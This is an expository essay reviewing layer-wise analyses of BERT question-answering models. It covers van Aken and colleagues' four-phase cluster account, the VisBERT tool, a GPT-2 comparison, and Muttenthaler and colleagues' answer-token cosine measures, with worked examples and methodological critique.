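# Where BERT question-answering models represent the question, the answer and the context, layer by layer

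## How BERT finds an answer in a text

BERT is a neural language model that researchers at Google released in 2018. In extractive question answering, one of its best-known uses, the model receives a question and a text, called the context, and marks the stretch of the context that answers the question, without writing any text of its own. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained the model on books and English Wikipedia to fill in hidden words and tell whether one passage followed another. They then fine-tuned it by training all of its parameters further on questions with marked answers. Their best system, an ensemble of several models, scored 93.2 on SQuAD, the standard test of the time, compared with 91.2 for people.

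BERT gives each word or piece of a word a vector at every layer, called its hidden state. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) plots these vectors layer by layer and describes four phases. In the last phase, the answer's vectors are separate from those of the other words. Whether such plots show how the model reaches its answer depends on what goes into the vectors and what the training rewards.

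### The input sequence

The example used throughout comes from McCormick's tutorial *Question Answering with a Fine-Tuned BERT*, which gives a BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD the question "How many parameters does BERT-large have?" The context describes the model's size and includes the words "for a total of 340M parameters". It also mentions 24 layers, an embedding size of 1,024 and a file of 1.34 gigabytes, so a number picked at random would probably be wrong.

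A tokenizer first cuts both texts into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. "340M" becomes two tokens, "340" and "##m", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Two special tokens frame the text: CLS, which opens every input, and SEP, which closes each part. The model receives one sequence:

CLS, question (9 tokens), SEP, context (58 tokens), SEP

That makes 70 tokens. BERT can take 512 at most.

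Each token then gets a starting vector, the sum of three learned vectors. The word embedding depends only on which vocabulary item the token is, and the position embedding depends on its place in the sequence. The segment embedding has two values, A for everything up to and including the first SEP and B for the rest. For example, the token "parameters" occurs once in the question, at position 3 counting from 0, and once in the context, at position 43. The two occurrences have the same word embedding and differ only in their position and segment embeddings. The segment embedding therefore adds a constant difference between question and context tokens before the first layer, which could by itself separate the two groups in a plot.

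### What a layer does to a hidden state

BERT is a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights. Each layer takes in one vector per token and computes a new vector for each token in two steps.

The first step is self-attention. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's hidden state. It takes the dot product of the query for "340" with the keys of all 70 tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average the 70 values. Each layer has 12 attention heads in BERT-base and 16 in BERT-large, which do this in parallel with different learned parameters. Information passes between tokens only through self-attention, so anything the vector for "340" holds about the question must have come from there.

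Attention in BERT runs in both directions. This helps in the example because the word that identifies "340M" as a number of parameters comes after it. When Devlin and colleagues restricted a version of BERT-base to left-to-right attention, its SQuAD score fell from 87.9 to 77.8.

The second step is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. It expands each token's vector to four times its length (from 768 to 3,072 numbers in BERT-base), applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length.

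Neither step replaces the hidden state. A residual connection adds the output of the step to its input, and a normalisation (LN) then rescales the sum:

a_i = LN(h_i + attention output for token i)

new h_i = LN(a_i + feed-forward output for a_i)

A hidden state in layer 12 is therefore the starting vector plus 24 successive additions, rescaled along the way. Much of the input can survive to the top layer. The residual path also links each token's vectors from one layer to the next, so researchers can speak of "the same token" at layer 3 and layer 10, even though its vector at layer 10 may hold a lot of information about neighbouring tokens.

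Papers number the layers differently. Van Aken and colleagues (2019) number 12 layers from 0 to 11, whereas *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* (Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva, 2020) numbers the layers of a six-layer model from 1 to 6. The 2019 paper also says that BERT-base's hidden states have 512 dimensions. The correct figure is 768, which the same group gives in *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020), a later paper describing a plotting tool.

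### The span head

Above the last layer sits the only part that fine-tuning adds from scratch, the span head. It consists of two learned vectors, w_s for the start of the answer and w_e for the end. Each token i with final hidden state h_i gets two scores:

s_i = w_s · h_i and e_i = w_e · h_i

A softmax turns the start scores into probabilities, and the end scores likewise:

P_start(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

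Devlin and colleagues write this sum over the words of the paragraph, but the usual code scores every token of the input, including the question and the special tokens. The model predicts the span from i to j with the highest s_i + e_j, among spans where j does not come before i. For McCormick's question it predicted "340 ##m", the correct answer.

Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a correct span from a to b is

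L = −log P_start(a) − log P_end(b)

(some code takes the mean of the two terms instead of the sum). A miniature version with four tokens, invented hidden states of two numbers each, w_s = (2, −1) and w_e = (−1, 2) shows the arithmetic:

| Token | Hidden state | Start score | P_start | End score | P_end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 340 | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.04 |
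| ##m | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.81 |
| parameters | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |

The span "340 ##m" has the highest score, 3 + 3 = 6. "340 ##m parameters" is second with 3 + 1 = 4. If "340 ##m" is the correct span, the loss is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. If the annotators had marked the longer span, the loss would be 0.21 + 2.21 = 2.42. The next training step would then change w_e and the weights of all the layers below to raise the end score of "parameters" and lower that of "##m".

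In this example the two answer tokens are 1.41 apart, while "parameters" is only 1 from each of them. The head still picks the right span because it scores each token only by how far its vector extends along w_s or w_e. A correct prediction therefore doesn't require the answer tokens to form a cluster. However, the loss pushes the first answer token to stand out from all the others along w_s, and the last one along w_e, so we should expect some separation at the top of a well-trained model. The loss doesn't directly push tokens in the middle of a longer answer in this way.

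Some questions have no answer in the context. Devlin and colleagues treat these as having an answer span that starts and ends at the CLS token. The model gives a real answer only if the best other span outscores the CLS span by a margin tuned on held-out data.

### Three sizes of model

Most layer-wise studies of question answering use BERT-base, BERT-large or a smaller relative called DistilBERT.

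| Model | Layers | Hidden state | Parameters | Segment embeddings | F1 on SQuAD 1.1 (development set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 110 million | yes | 88.5 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 340 million | yes | 90.9 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 768 | 66 million | no | 85.8 |

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) initialized a smaller model with every other layer of BERT and removed the segment embeddings, so that only SEP and the order of the tokens mark where the question ends. They then trained the smaller model to reproduce the full model's output probabilities, with an additional loss term that aligns the directions of the two models' hidden states. Because DistilBERT is derived from BERT in this way, a pattern found in both BERT-base and DistilBERT is weaker evidence than two independent findings.

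### Datasets and measures

Most of this work uses the dataset SQuAD 1.1, introduced in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the text. A typical question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", with the answer "gravity". *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions whose answers are not in the paragraph, although it contains something that looks like an answer. The combined set is SQuAD 2.0.

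SQuAD questions rarely take more than one sentence of the text to answer. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions, most of which require two paragraphs. Crowd workers marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences that the answer depends on. In the "distractor" version of the task, eight irrelevant paragraphs accompany the two relevant ones. This is too much text for BERT, so van Aken and colleagues cut the distracting material by a factor of 2.7. They also dropped the yes/no questions, which can't be answered with a span of the text. SQuAD has no marked supporting facts, so they used the sentence that contains the answer as the supporting fact.

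The bAbI tasks are 20 kinds of simple, artificial puzzle that Weston, Bordes and colleagues generated from a simulated world in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). In the deduction task, for instance, sheep are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a sheep, and the question is what Gertrude fears. Some bAbI answers don't occur in their context, so van Aken and colleagues appended all possible answers to the end of the text. Researchers still use both datasets. *KGCaRe* (2026) includes a test on 500 HotpotQA questions, and *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) draws on bAbI.

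Three more datasets use material other than English encyclopedia text and puzzles. *SubjQA* (Bjerva, Bhutani and colleagues, 2020) has over 10,000 questions on customer reviews, most of them asking for opinions. Its answers are six or seven tokens long, compared with two or three in SQuAD, which matters for any measure of how close together the tokens of one answer lie. *DuoRC* (Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2018) uses two plot summaries of each film and has 186,089 question-answer pairs. Workers wrote the questions from one summary and answered them from either the same summary (SelfRC) or the other one (ParaphraseRC). They copied the answer straight from the text in 70% of SelfRC cases and half of ParaphraseRC cases, and the remaining answers suit a span head poorly. *A Span-Extraction Dataset for Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced CMRC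 2018, which contains nearly 20,000 questions on Chinese Wikipedia.

Two measures compare a predicted span with the correct one. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that are correct) and recall (the share of correct words that the prediction contains). If the reference is "340M" and the prediction is "340M parameters", precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67 and exact match is 0. CMRC 2018 computes the overlap on Chinese characters instead of words.

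Macro F1 is a different measure, used for classifiers. It is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. Suppose that 80% of sentences are irrelevant to a question and a classifier labels every sentence irrelevant. Its accuracy is 80%, but its macro F1 is only 0.44 because its F1 for relevant sentences is zero.

### Tools for examining hidden states

To plot BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, researchers project them onto a plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and a plot shows the first two. In VisBERT, van Aken and colleagues fit PCA separately for each example and layer, so a token's position in one layer's plot cannot be compared with its position in the next. The other common method, t-SNE, arranges the points so that near neighbours in the full space stay close together on the plane, but it preserves the distances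 between far-apart groups much less faithfully.

Other tools work in the full space. The k-means algorithm divides the vectors into k groups, where the analyst chooses k: it assigns each vector to the nearest group mean, recomputes the means and repeats until the groups stop changing. It returns k groups whether or not the data have any. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and disregards their lengths:

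cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the four-token example, "340" has a similarity of 0.80 with "##m", the other answer token, and 0.95 with "parameters", which is outside the answer. By this measure too, "340" is closer to a token outside the answer than to the other token in it.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of one layer while BERT's weights stay fixed. Van Aken and colleagues, for example, pool a sentence's token vectors into a single vector and train a two-layer network to predict from that vector whether the sentence is a supporting fact. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states encode that information. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses the information, because that requires testing whether changing it changes the answer.

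## Token clusters and the four-phase account

Van Aken and colleagues studied BERT's hidden states because, by 2019, Jain and Wallace had argued that attention weights, which show which tokens each token draws on, can be a poor guide to why a model made its prediction. Hidden states reflect everything a layer does, including its feed-forward step. The researchers asked whether BERT breaks a question into parts, as a person might, whether particular layers do particular jobs, what fine-tuning changes, and whether the layers show why a prediction went wrong. They answered the first two questions with the four-phase account, which they based on plots of token clusters.

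### From hidden states to plots

They fine-tuned a separate model for each dataset and analysed BERT-base on SQuAD and bAbI, and BERT-large on HotpotQA. BERT scored 87.9 on SQuAD and 93.4 on bAbI. On HotpotQA it scored 56.8, below an older model's 66.0, but it scored 80.4 when the context contained only the supporting facts.

They drew random questions from each test set, including some the model had answered correctly and some it had not. They ran each one through the model and saved the hidden state of every token after every layer, leaving out the filler tokens that pad short inputs to a standard length. For an input of 100 tokens, BERT-base produces 12 sets of 100 points, each with 768 coordinates.

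They tried three projections: PCA, t-SNE and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. They present their findings with PCA because it showed "the most distinct clusters". Choosing a projection this way is reasonable for making a readable picture, but it favours the conclusion that clusters exist.

To check that the clusters also exist in the full space, they ran k-means on the original vectors. For each layer they set k according to the number of clusters they had seen in the PCA plot, and they report that the resulting groups matched the plot. This is a weak check, because k-means keeps the squared distances within each group small and so tends to cut the data across the directions of greatest variance, which are the ones PCA plots. If an analyst sees two clusters in an elongated cloud of points with no gap in the middle and sets k to 2,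 k-means will return one group for each half of the cloud, and the groups will match the plot.

The check partly guards against mistaking overlap on the plane for closeness in the full space, since k-means would probably have grouped the overlapping tokens differently if they lay far apart there. Van Aken and colleagues don't report how many tokens fall in the same cluster under both groupings. The check would have been stronger with that figure and with a k chosen without looking at the plot.

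### Four phases in two examples

Two questions illustrate the phases, one from SQuAD and one from bAbI. The SQuAD question is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" The context is a paragraph about school detention, and its first sentence names several countries, including the UK and Ireland, where schools commonly use this punishment. The correct answer is "detention".

The bAbI question is "What is Emily afraid of?" The context is eight short sentences about animals and their fears. To answer "cats", the model has to combine "Emily is a wolf" with "Wolves are afraid of cats".

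| Phase | Layers | "detention" (SQuAD) | "cats" (bAbI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical clusters | early | School words form one cluster and country words another | Names and animals form clusters |
| Entities joined to their attributes | middle | "detention", "schools", "countries" and country names lie together | "Emily" lies with "wolf" and "wolves" |
| Question joined to supporting facts | third quarter | Question tokens lie with the tokens of the first sentence | Question tokens lie with "Wolves are afraid of cats" |
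| Answer set apart | last | "detention" lies apart from all other tokens | "cats" lies apart from all other tokens |

**Topical clusters.** The plots for this phase show the second layer of each model. Van Aken and colleagues liken the clusters to those of Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. We should expect this resemblance, because the residual connections carry much of each token's word embedding upward. After only two layers, words with similar embeddings should still lie close together. A plot of the starting vectors would show whether the early layers create these clusters or preserve them.

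**Entities and attributes.** According to van Aken and colleagues, tokens in the middle layers are grouped by how they relate in the given text, and no longer by general topic. The "detention" cluster contains a practice and the places that use it, and the "Emily" cluster contains half of the deduction the puzzle requires. But every word they list from the "detention" cluster is in the first sentence of the context, and "Emily" and "wolf" also share a sentence.

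Van Aken and colleagues found that tokens also cluster by sentence. When they coloured the tokens of a SQuAD example by sentence at layer 7 of 12 (counting from 0), each sentence's tokens lay together. They attribute this to the position embedding, which BERT adds only once, before the first layer. A cluster of words from one sentence could therefore reflect their position in the text as well as their relation to one another. "Wolves" comes from a different sentence than "Emily", but it is the plural of "wolf", so a topical cluster would also include it.

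**Question and supporting facts.** Next, the question tokens move into the same region as the sentence that the answer depends on. Van Aken and colleagues compare this to how older question-answering systems filter text by its similarity to the question. In some examples, the question tokens make this move in lower layers.

The SQuAD example is less convincing than the bAbI example because its question and supporting fact share the words "common", "UK" and "Ireland", as well as "punishment" in the singular and plural. They would therefore lie fairly close together in any space that reflects word meaning. Shared words explain the bAbI example less easily. Four of its eight sentences contain "afraid of", and the question tokens cluster with the one that holds the answer. They do not cluster with the other supporting fact, "Emily is a wolf", even though it contains the name from the question.

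**The answer.** In the last layers, most of the earlier clusters dissolve. The answer tokens, and sometimes those of other candidate answers, separate from the remaining tokens, which form one or more uniform clusters. For "detention", this happens at layer 11 (counting from 0), the last of the 12. We would expect this from the training loss. Both answers are a single token, so these two plots can't show whether the tokens of a longer answer stay together.

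### What wrong answers look like

Van Aken and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In one, the model is fairly confident of a wrong answer, and the plots show the usual phases but centre on the wrong words. In a SQuAD example where the model wrongly predicted "lectures", the question tokens had clustered with the sentence containing that word, and the sentence with the correct answer did not stand out.

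The phases don't appear when the model has little confidence in its answer, which often means that the answer is far from the correct one. Instead, most tokens stay in one uniform cluster, or the topical clusters of the early layers persist to the top layer. In 2020 van Aken and colleagues added a rule of thumb: if the wrong answer is of the right type, such as one person's name in place of another's, the model has often picked the wrong supporting fact. If the type is also wrong, the phases have usually broken down.

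Van Aken and colleagues conclude from such cases that one can recognize errors even in early layers. But when the model is confidently wrong, the plot looks like that of a correct prediction. A reader can tell the difference only by knowing which sentence the question should have clustered with, and therefore roughly where the answer is. Low confidence might be easier to spot without such knowledge, but they did not test whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones using unlabelled plots. They also don't report how they measured confidence, though they could have taken it directly from the span head's probabilities.

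### The comparison with GPT-2

To test whether the phases occur only in BERT, van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model built to continue text. This version has 12 layers, like BERT-base, and 117 million parameters.

The GPT-2 plots showed only two clusters, one for the first token of the input and one for all the other tokens, in every layer except the embedding layer, the first layer and the last. Van Aken and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-2 attends particularly to the first token, which was often the question word, and they left that token out when they fitted the projection.

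*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a better explanation of the stray cluster. It found that a few numbers in a model's hidden states can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In GPT-2, these numbers occur only at the starting token. In the models whose layers the paper traced, they appear after the first few layers and shrink in the last few, much as the stray cluster did in 2019.

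The values hardly depend on the input. In LLaMA2-7B, a larger model from Meta, Sun and colleagues replaced them with their average over many texts, and mean accuracy on five tests stayed at 68.9%. Setting them to zero cut it to 36.8%. The model therefore depends on these values, but as constants that contain almost no information about the particular text. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, had the same problem with GPT-2 and LLaMA and often omitted the first token because of it. The most conspicuous cluster in the 2019 plots of GPT-2 was thus unrelated to the question.

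Van Aken and colleagues plotted the last layer for the question about Emily without the first token. The question and the supporting fact stood apart from the other tokens, as in BERT, but so did the irrelevant sentence "Sheep are afraid of wolves". The answer "cats" was not fully separated from the rest of its sentence.

This is because GPT-2's attention runs only from left to right. "Wolves are afraid of cats" is the first sentence of the context and "Emily is a wolf" is the sixth, so the hidden state of "cats" in the first sentence cannot depend on what kind of animal Emily is, at any layer, and cannot single out "cats" as the answer. For the same reason, the separation of the first sentence cannot result from the deduction. It may reflect the words "afraid of", which also appear in the question and in the irrelevant sentence about sheep.

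GPT-2 nevertheless scored 99.9 on bAbI, better than BERT's 93.4. Tokens near the end of the input can draw on all the sentences, and the model can produce its answer from those tokens. A model can therefore solve these puzzles almost perfectly without separating the answer from the rest of the supporting fact. However, van Aken and colleagues trained bAbI models both with a span head and with a head that picks the answer from a fixed list, and they don't say which head the plotted GPT-2 had. A model that picks from a fixed list doesn't need to separate a token in the text.

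They conclude that their analysis "extends beyond the BERT architecture". For the final phase, their own plot suggests the opposite.

### VisBERT

The 2019 paper could show only a few examples. VisBERT, a web tool that van Aken and colleagues released in 2020, lets users look at others. A user picks one of three fine-tuned models and a test question, or enters a new question and context. The tool gives the model's answer and a PCA plot of the tokens, with a slider to move through the layers. Colours mark the question, the supporting facts, the predicted answer and the rest of the context, and the user can hide any group. The code is public, so researchers can also load their own models.

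The accompanying paper reports that the model joins the question with the supporting facts in the third quarter of its layers (layers 7 to 9 of 12, or 13 to 18 of 24). It also reports that questions requiring several steps of reasoning produce a separate cluster for each step.

Its main example, however, shows that the phases overlap. At layer 10 of the 12-layer SQuAD model, two phases are visible at once: the predicted answer is already separate on the right of the plot, while the question and the supporting fact still form a cluster in the middle. Van Aken and colleagues allowed for this in 2019, noting that BERT takes in the whole input at once and can run several processes at the same time. But assigning a layer to a single phase becomes less meaningful as the overlap grows.

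Next to the slider, the tool displays an estimate of which phase the current layer belongs to, so that users can compare it with what they see. The paper doesn't explain how the tool makes this estimate, and a user who reads the label first is likely to look for the matching pattern. Users can also add distracting sentences and watch both the plot and the answer change, which is a more useful test. Van Aken and colleagues recommend this but report no results from it.

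### From clusters to steps of reasoning

The inference from the plots to the way BERT works needs four premises:

1. Tokens whose hidden states lie close together are related in meaning.
2. The clusters in the plot are also clusters in the full space.
3. The examples are typical.
4. When the clusters change between layers, the model has carried out a step towards the answer.

Van Aken and colleagues note that there is no known way to interpret positions in BERT's vector space, so they treat distance as an indication of semantic relation. But their own results show that distance also reflects other things. They attribute the sentence clusters at layer 7 to the tokens' positions in the text, and GPT-2's first token lies far from the others because its vector contains a few huge constants.

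Distance also counts all 768 coordinates equally, whereas the next layer multiplies them by learned weights that can amplify some directions and ignore others. Tokens that lie close together can still get very different scores, as the small example of the span head showed. Tokens that are close in the plot may be related in meaning, but confirming this requires ruling out position, sentence membership and shared words as explanations.

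The k-means comparison is the only direct support van Aken and colleagues offer for the plot reflecting the full space. Muttenthaler and colleagues provide some indirect support. They projected hidden states with both PCA and t-SNE and saw the question and the answer apart from the context. Because the two methods work quite differently, the separation of the answer is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. This result doesn't support the earlier phases. If anything, the question's separation from the context fits poorly with the claim that the question joins one of the context's sentences.

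**Typical examples.** Random selection is the right way to start, but van Aken and colleagues don't report how many examples they inspected, how many went through all four phases or what would have counted as a failure to do so. They call the two examples they present "representative". If both had been drawn blindly from one pool, a pattern that holds in only 22% of cases would still appear in both one time in twenty. For thirty out of thirty examples to match with the same probability, the pattern would have to hold in about 90% of cases, so even a modest count would have been much more informative.

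The four-phase account is most doubtful for HotpotQA. Van Aken and colleagues report the phases there too, but they infer from a probe that the model fails to identify the supporting facts, and they blame its poor score on this. If they are right, the question tokens must often have clustered with the wrong sentences or with none.

Later work has not reported the missing count. *Subjective Question Answering* (2020) contains similar plots for questions about subjective topics, using one randomly chosen example per type of outcome. Winter, a joint lead author on the 2019 paper, calls the phases "highly consistent and visually distinctive" across all three datasets in his 2024 dissertation, *Analysis and Domain-Transfer of Transformer Language Models in Limited Data Environments*, but also gives no numbers. His closing discussion more cautiously describes the meaning of the phases as a matter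 of "subjective interpretations" that need further evaluation, and warns against attributing human abilities to such models.

To support treating the clusters as steps, Van Aken and colleagues compare the phases to the way a person might work through a text. They also compare them to the traditional language-processing pipeline, in which separate programs identify word classes, then names, then the links between them. For the pipeline comparison they cite *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which found, using probes, that BERT encodes such information in roughly the traditional order.

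That order holds on average over many sentences. When Tenney and colleagues followed single sentences through the layers, they found that BERT can leave an ambiguity unresolved at first or revise an earlier decision using later information. The average order is therefore little evidence of what the clusters in a plot of one question mean.

The comparison also gives little support to the stronger idea that each layer has a distinct function. Van Aken and colleagues suggest that BERT may be modular enough for different layers to be trained on different tasks. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but finds that the information useful for a task is spread over several layers. It advises against relying on the output of a single best layer.

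In the "lectures" example, the question's tokens clustered with those of the wrong sentence, and the model then took its answer from that sentence. The clustering may have caused the wrong answer. Alternatively, something else about the sentence, such as a word of the expected type, may have caused both the clustering and the answer. The plot would look the same either way. Telling the two explanations apart would require altering the hidden states in the layers where the clustering occurs and checking whether the answer changes, but van Aken and colleagues only observed the model.

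## Separation of the answer tokens from the context

In the last of the four phases, the answer tokens are separated from the rest of the text. This can mean that they lie far from the other tokens, or that they lie close to one another. The first and last tokens of an answer could both lie far from the context but in opposite directions, so evidence that the answer is separated from the context does not by itself show that the answer's tokens are similar to one another.

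### What the training loss requires

The span head can give a token a high probability only if the token's score is well above the others. Suppose that an input has 150 tokens and that 149 of them have the same start score. For the remaining token to have a start probability of 0.9, it needs nine times the combined weight of the others. Its score must therefore exceed theirs by

ln(9 × 149) ≈ 7.2

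The start score is w_s · h, so a gap of 7.2 means that this token's hidden state is at least 7.2 / |w_s| away from every other token's, where |w_s| is the length of w_s. In practice the other scores differ, but even if one other token held all the remaining probability, its score would have to be 2.2 lower. A start probability of 0.3 requires a gap of only 4.2, which may be why van Aken and colleagues saw little separation when the model's confidence was low.

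Confident prediction therefore produces some separation at the last layer, so finding it there is little evidence of how the model reached its answer. The arithmetic concerns only one direction out of 768, and the gap may not show in a plot if the tokens vary more in other directions. It also applies only to the last layer, because the head takes no other layer as input. The loss affects lower layers through the layers above them, but it doesn't require any particular gap there. The arithmetic applies to whichever token gets the high probability, correct or not.

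The loss does not require the answer's tokens to be similar. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (2020) notes that leading systems of the time modelled the start and end positions as independent. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) makes the same assumption because considering every possible span would take a lot of computation. Neither term of the loss compares the hidden states of the first and last answer tokens. If anything, the loss makes these states less similar, since it treats the last token as a wrong start and the first as a wrong end.

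A made-up example with two coordinates shows how much freedom this leaves. In it, w_s = (1, 1), w_e = (1, −1), and the 148 tokens outside a two-token answer are at (0, 0).

| First answer token | Last answer token | Probability of the correct start (and of the correct end) | Cosine similarity of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 7.2) | (0, −7.2) | 0.90 | −1 |
| (3.6, 3.6) | (3.6, −3.6) | 0.90 | 0 |
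| (4.8, 2.4) | (4.8, −2.4) | 0.89 | 0.6 |

In all three rows, both answer tokens are more than 5 away from the context, and the loss is almost the same. So if trained models regularly look like the last row, the loss alone doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is that the first coordinate marks a token as part of the answer and raises both of its scores. A single feature used for both ends of the answer may be easier to learn than two unrelated ones.

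Some systems also score the start and end together. The system in *Pruning the Index Contents for Memory Efficient Open-Domain QA* (2021) has separate start and end vectors like BERT's, plus a joint score that multiplies the end token's hidden state by a transformed version of the start token's. Training with this joint score relates the two hidden states to each other, but it doesn't require them to be similar, because the transformation is learned.

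### Similarity within the answer

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured this similarity. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 or SubjQA and, like van Aken and colleagues, began with plots. One plot in *Subjective Question Answering*, Muttenthaler's master's thesis, shows the question "how was the end?" with the answer "The ending was disappointing". In the first of the model's six layers, words of the same grammatical kind lie together, such as the instances of "the". By the fourth layer, the question, the answer and the context occupy separate regions. Another plot shows a question about the quality of a chicken dish that the model answered incorrectly. There, the tokens of the correct answer stayed mixed with the context.

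To go beyond single examples, they computed one number for each question at each layer. They applied PCA to the hidden states of that input, kept enough components to preserve 95% of the variance, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answer tokens:

mean cosine = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{j<k} cos(h_j, h_k)

Here n is the number of answer tokens. A two-token answer has one pair and a seven-token answer has 21. A one-token answer has none, which would make the formula divide by zero, so they left out questions with one-token answers. They also left out unanswerable questions, because the correct "answer" to those is the single CLS token. The results therefore don't cover the kind of answer that van Aken and colleagues used to illustrate the last phase.

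The thesis describes the PCA step as a way to remove noise, and mentions that keeping only 90% of the variance gave "less insightful" results, so the results influenced the choice of 95%. But PCA has a larger effect on the measure, because it normally starts by subtracting the mean of all the vectors. Cosine similarity then depends on directions from the centre of the input's tokens instead of from zero. In the earlier four-token example, "340" and "##m" have a cosine similarity of 0.80. Subtracting the centre of the four tokens, (1, 1), reduces it to 0. With 96 more context tokens at (0, 0), the centre would move close to (0, 0) and the similarity would rise to 0.79.

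In a long text, the mean cosine is high when the answer tokens differ from most of the context in the same direction. It therefore partly measures how separate they are from the context, even though the formula uses only answer tokens.

The table gives the mean cosine for correct predictions minus the mean for wrong ones, on the test sets. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant after correcting for testing six layers.

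| Layer (of 6) | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.031 | −0.034* |
| 2 | +0.021 | −0.031* |
| 3 | +0.028 | −0.020 |
| 4 | +0.023 | +0.109* |
| 5 | +0.094* | +0.133* |
| 6 | +0.095* | +0.129* |

On both datasets, similarity in the upper layers is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, though the two groups overlap considerably. On SubjQA, the mean cosine similarity at layer 5 exceeds 0.5 for about 64% of correct predictions and 29% of wrong ones.

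Muttenthaler and colleagues infer that a wrong prediction "starts being erroneous at layer 4". The averages show only where similarity begins to correlate with correct predictions, and even that is uncertain for SQuAD, where the difference at layer 4 was significant on the development set but not on the test set. The thesis is more careful and says that the results "reflect correlation rather than causation". It suggests adding a loss term that rewards similarity between answer tokens in the top layers. If this improved the model's answers, it would be evidence that similarity contributes to correct predictions, but the thesis leaves the experiment to later work.

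Another difficulty is that both works measure the similarity of tokens in the correct span, even when the model predicts a different one. In those cases, we would expect the correct span's tokens to resemble ordinary context. Comparing right and wrong predictions then mainly compares spans the model predicted with spans it didn't, and the training loss already gives a reason for those to differ in the top layers.

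Comparing predicted spans in both groups would be more informative. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that wrongly predicted spans also stay mixed with the context, but they base this on plots. Van Aken and colleagues reported the opposite for confident errors, whose plots look like those of correct answers.

Neither of Muttenthaler's two works compares the answer with other stretches of the same context. Neighbouring tokens may be fairly similar because they share a sentence and have similar positions. The answer "The ending was disappointing" could be a whole sentence, and van Aken and colleagues had already observed that the tokens of a sentence cluster. Showing that the answer's tokens are unusually close would require comparing their mean cosine similarity with that of other four-word stretches from the same review.

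### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the cosines to predict whether DistilBERT had answered correctly. They gave a small classifier the mean and standard deviation of the cosines at each of the six layers. They trained it on 700 SQuAD and 475 SubjQA questions and tested it on 843 other SQuAD and 1,145 other SubjQA questions.

The paper calls the method unsupervised because it needs no labels for the questions it evaluates, but it does need labels to train the classifier. The paper doesn't make clear which span the classifier used. If the cosines come from the correct span, the method also needs the correct answer to every test question, which would make prediction unnecessary.

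The main baseline used nine "heuristic" features, including the length of the predicted answer and several measures of how many words it shares with the question. One of the nine, the cosine between the average hidden states of the answer and the question in the last layer, is geometric, so the baseline doesn't rely only on surface features. The paper doesn't report how well the baseline does without that feature.

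| Features given to the classifier | Macro F1 on SQuAD | Macro F1 on SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the more common outcome) | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| Average hidden states of answer and question | 63.6 | 46.4 |
| Heuristics | 87.2 | 61.9 |
| Raw cosine features | 49.2 | 69.4 |
| Best combination of heuristics and cosines | 88.4 | 76.4 |

On SQuAD, the raw cosine features are barely better than always predicting the more common outcome. Adding cosine information to the heuristics gains 1.2 points, which is probably only a few questions, since the less common outcome occurs about 135 times in the test set. On SubjQA, the cosines beat the heuristics, and combining the two gains 14.5 points. Answer length may explain part of this difference. SubjQA's answers have six or seven tokens, so the mean cosine is taken over 15 to 21 pairs of tokens. A typical SQuAD answer has only one to three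 pairs, so its mean is much noisier.

The paper's abstract instead gives accuracies of 91.4% on SQuAD and 80.7% on SubjQA. These are less impressive than they sound, because always guessing the more common outcome would be right 84% of the time on SQuAD and 73% on SubjQA. The first row of the table implies these percentages. If a share p of predictions has the more common outcome, always guessing it gives an accuracy of p and a macro F1 of p / (1 + p).

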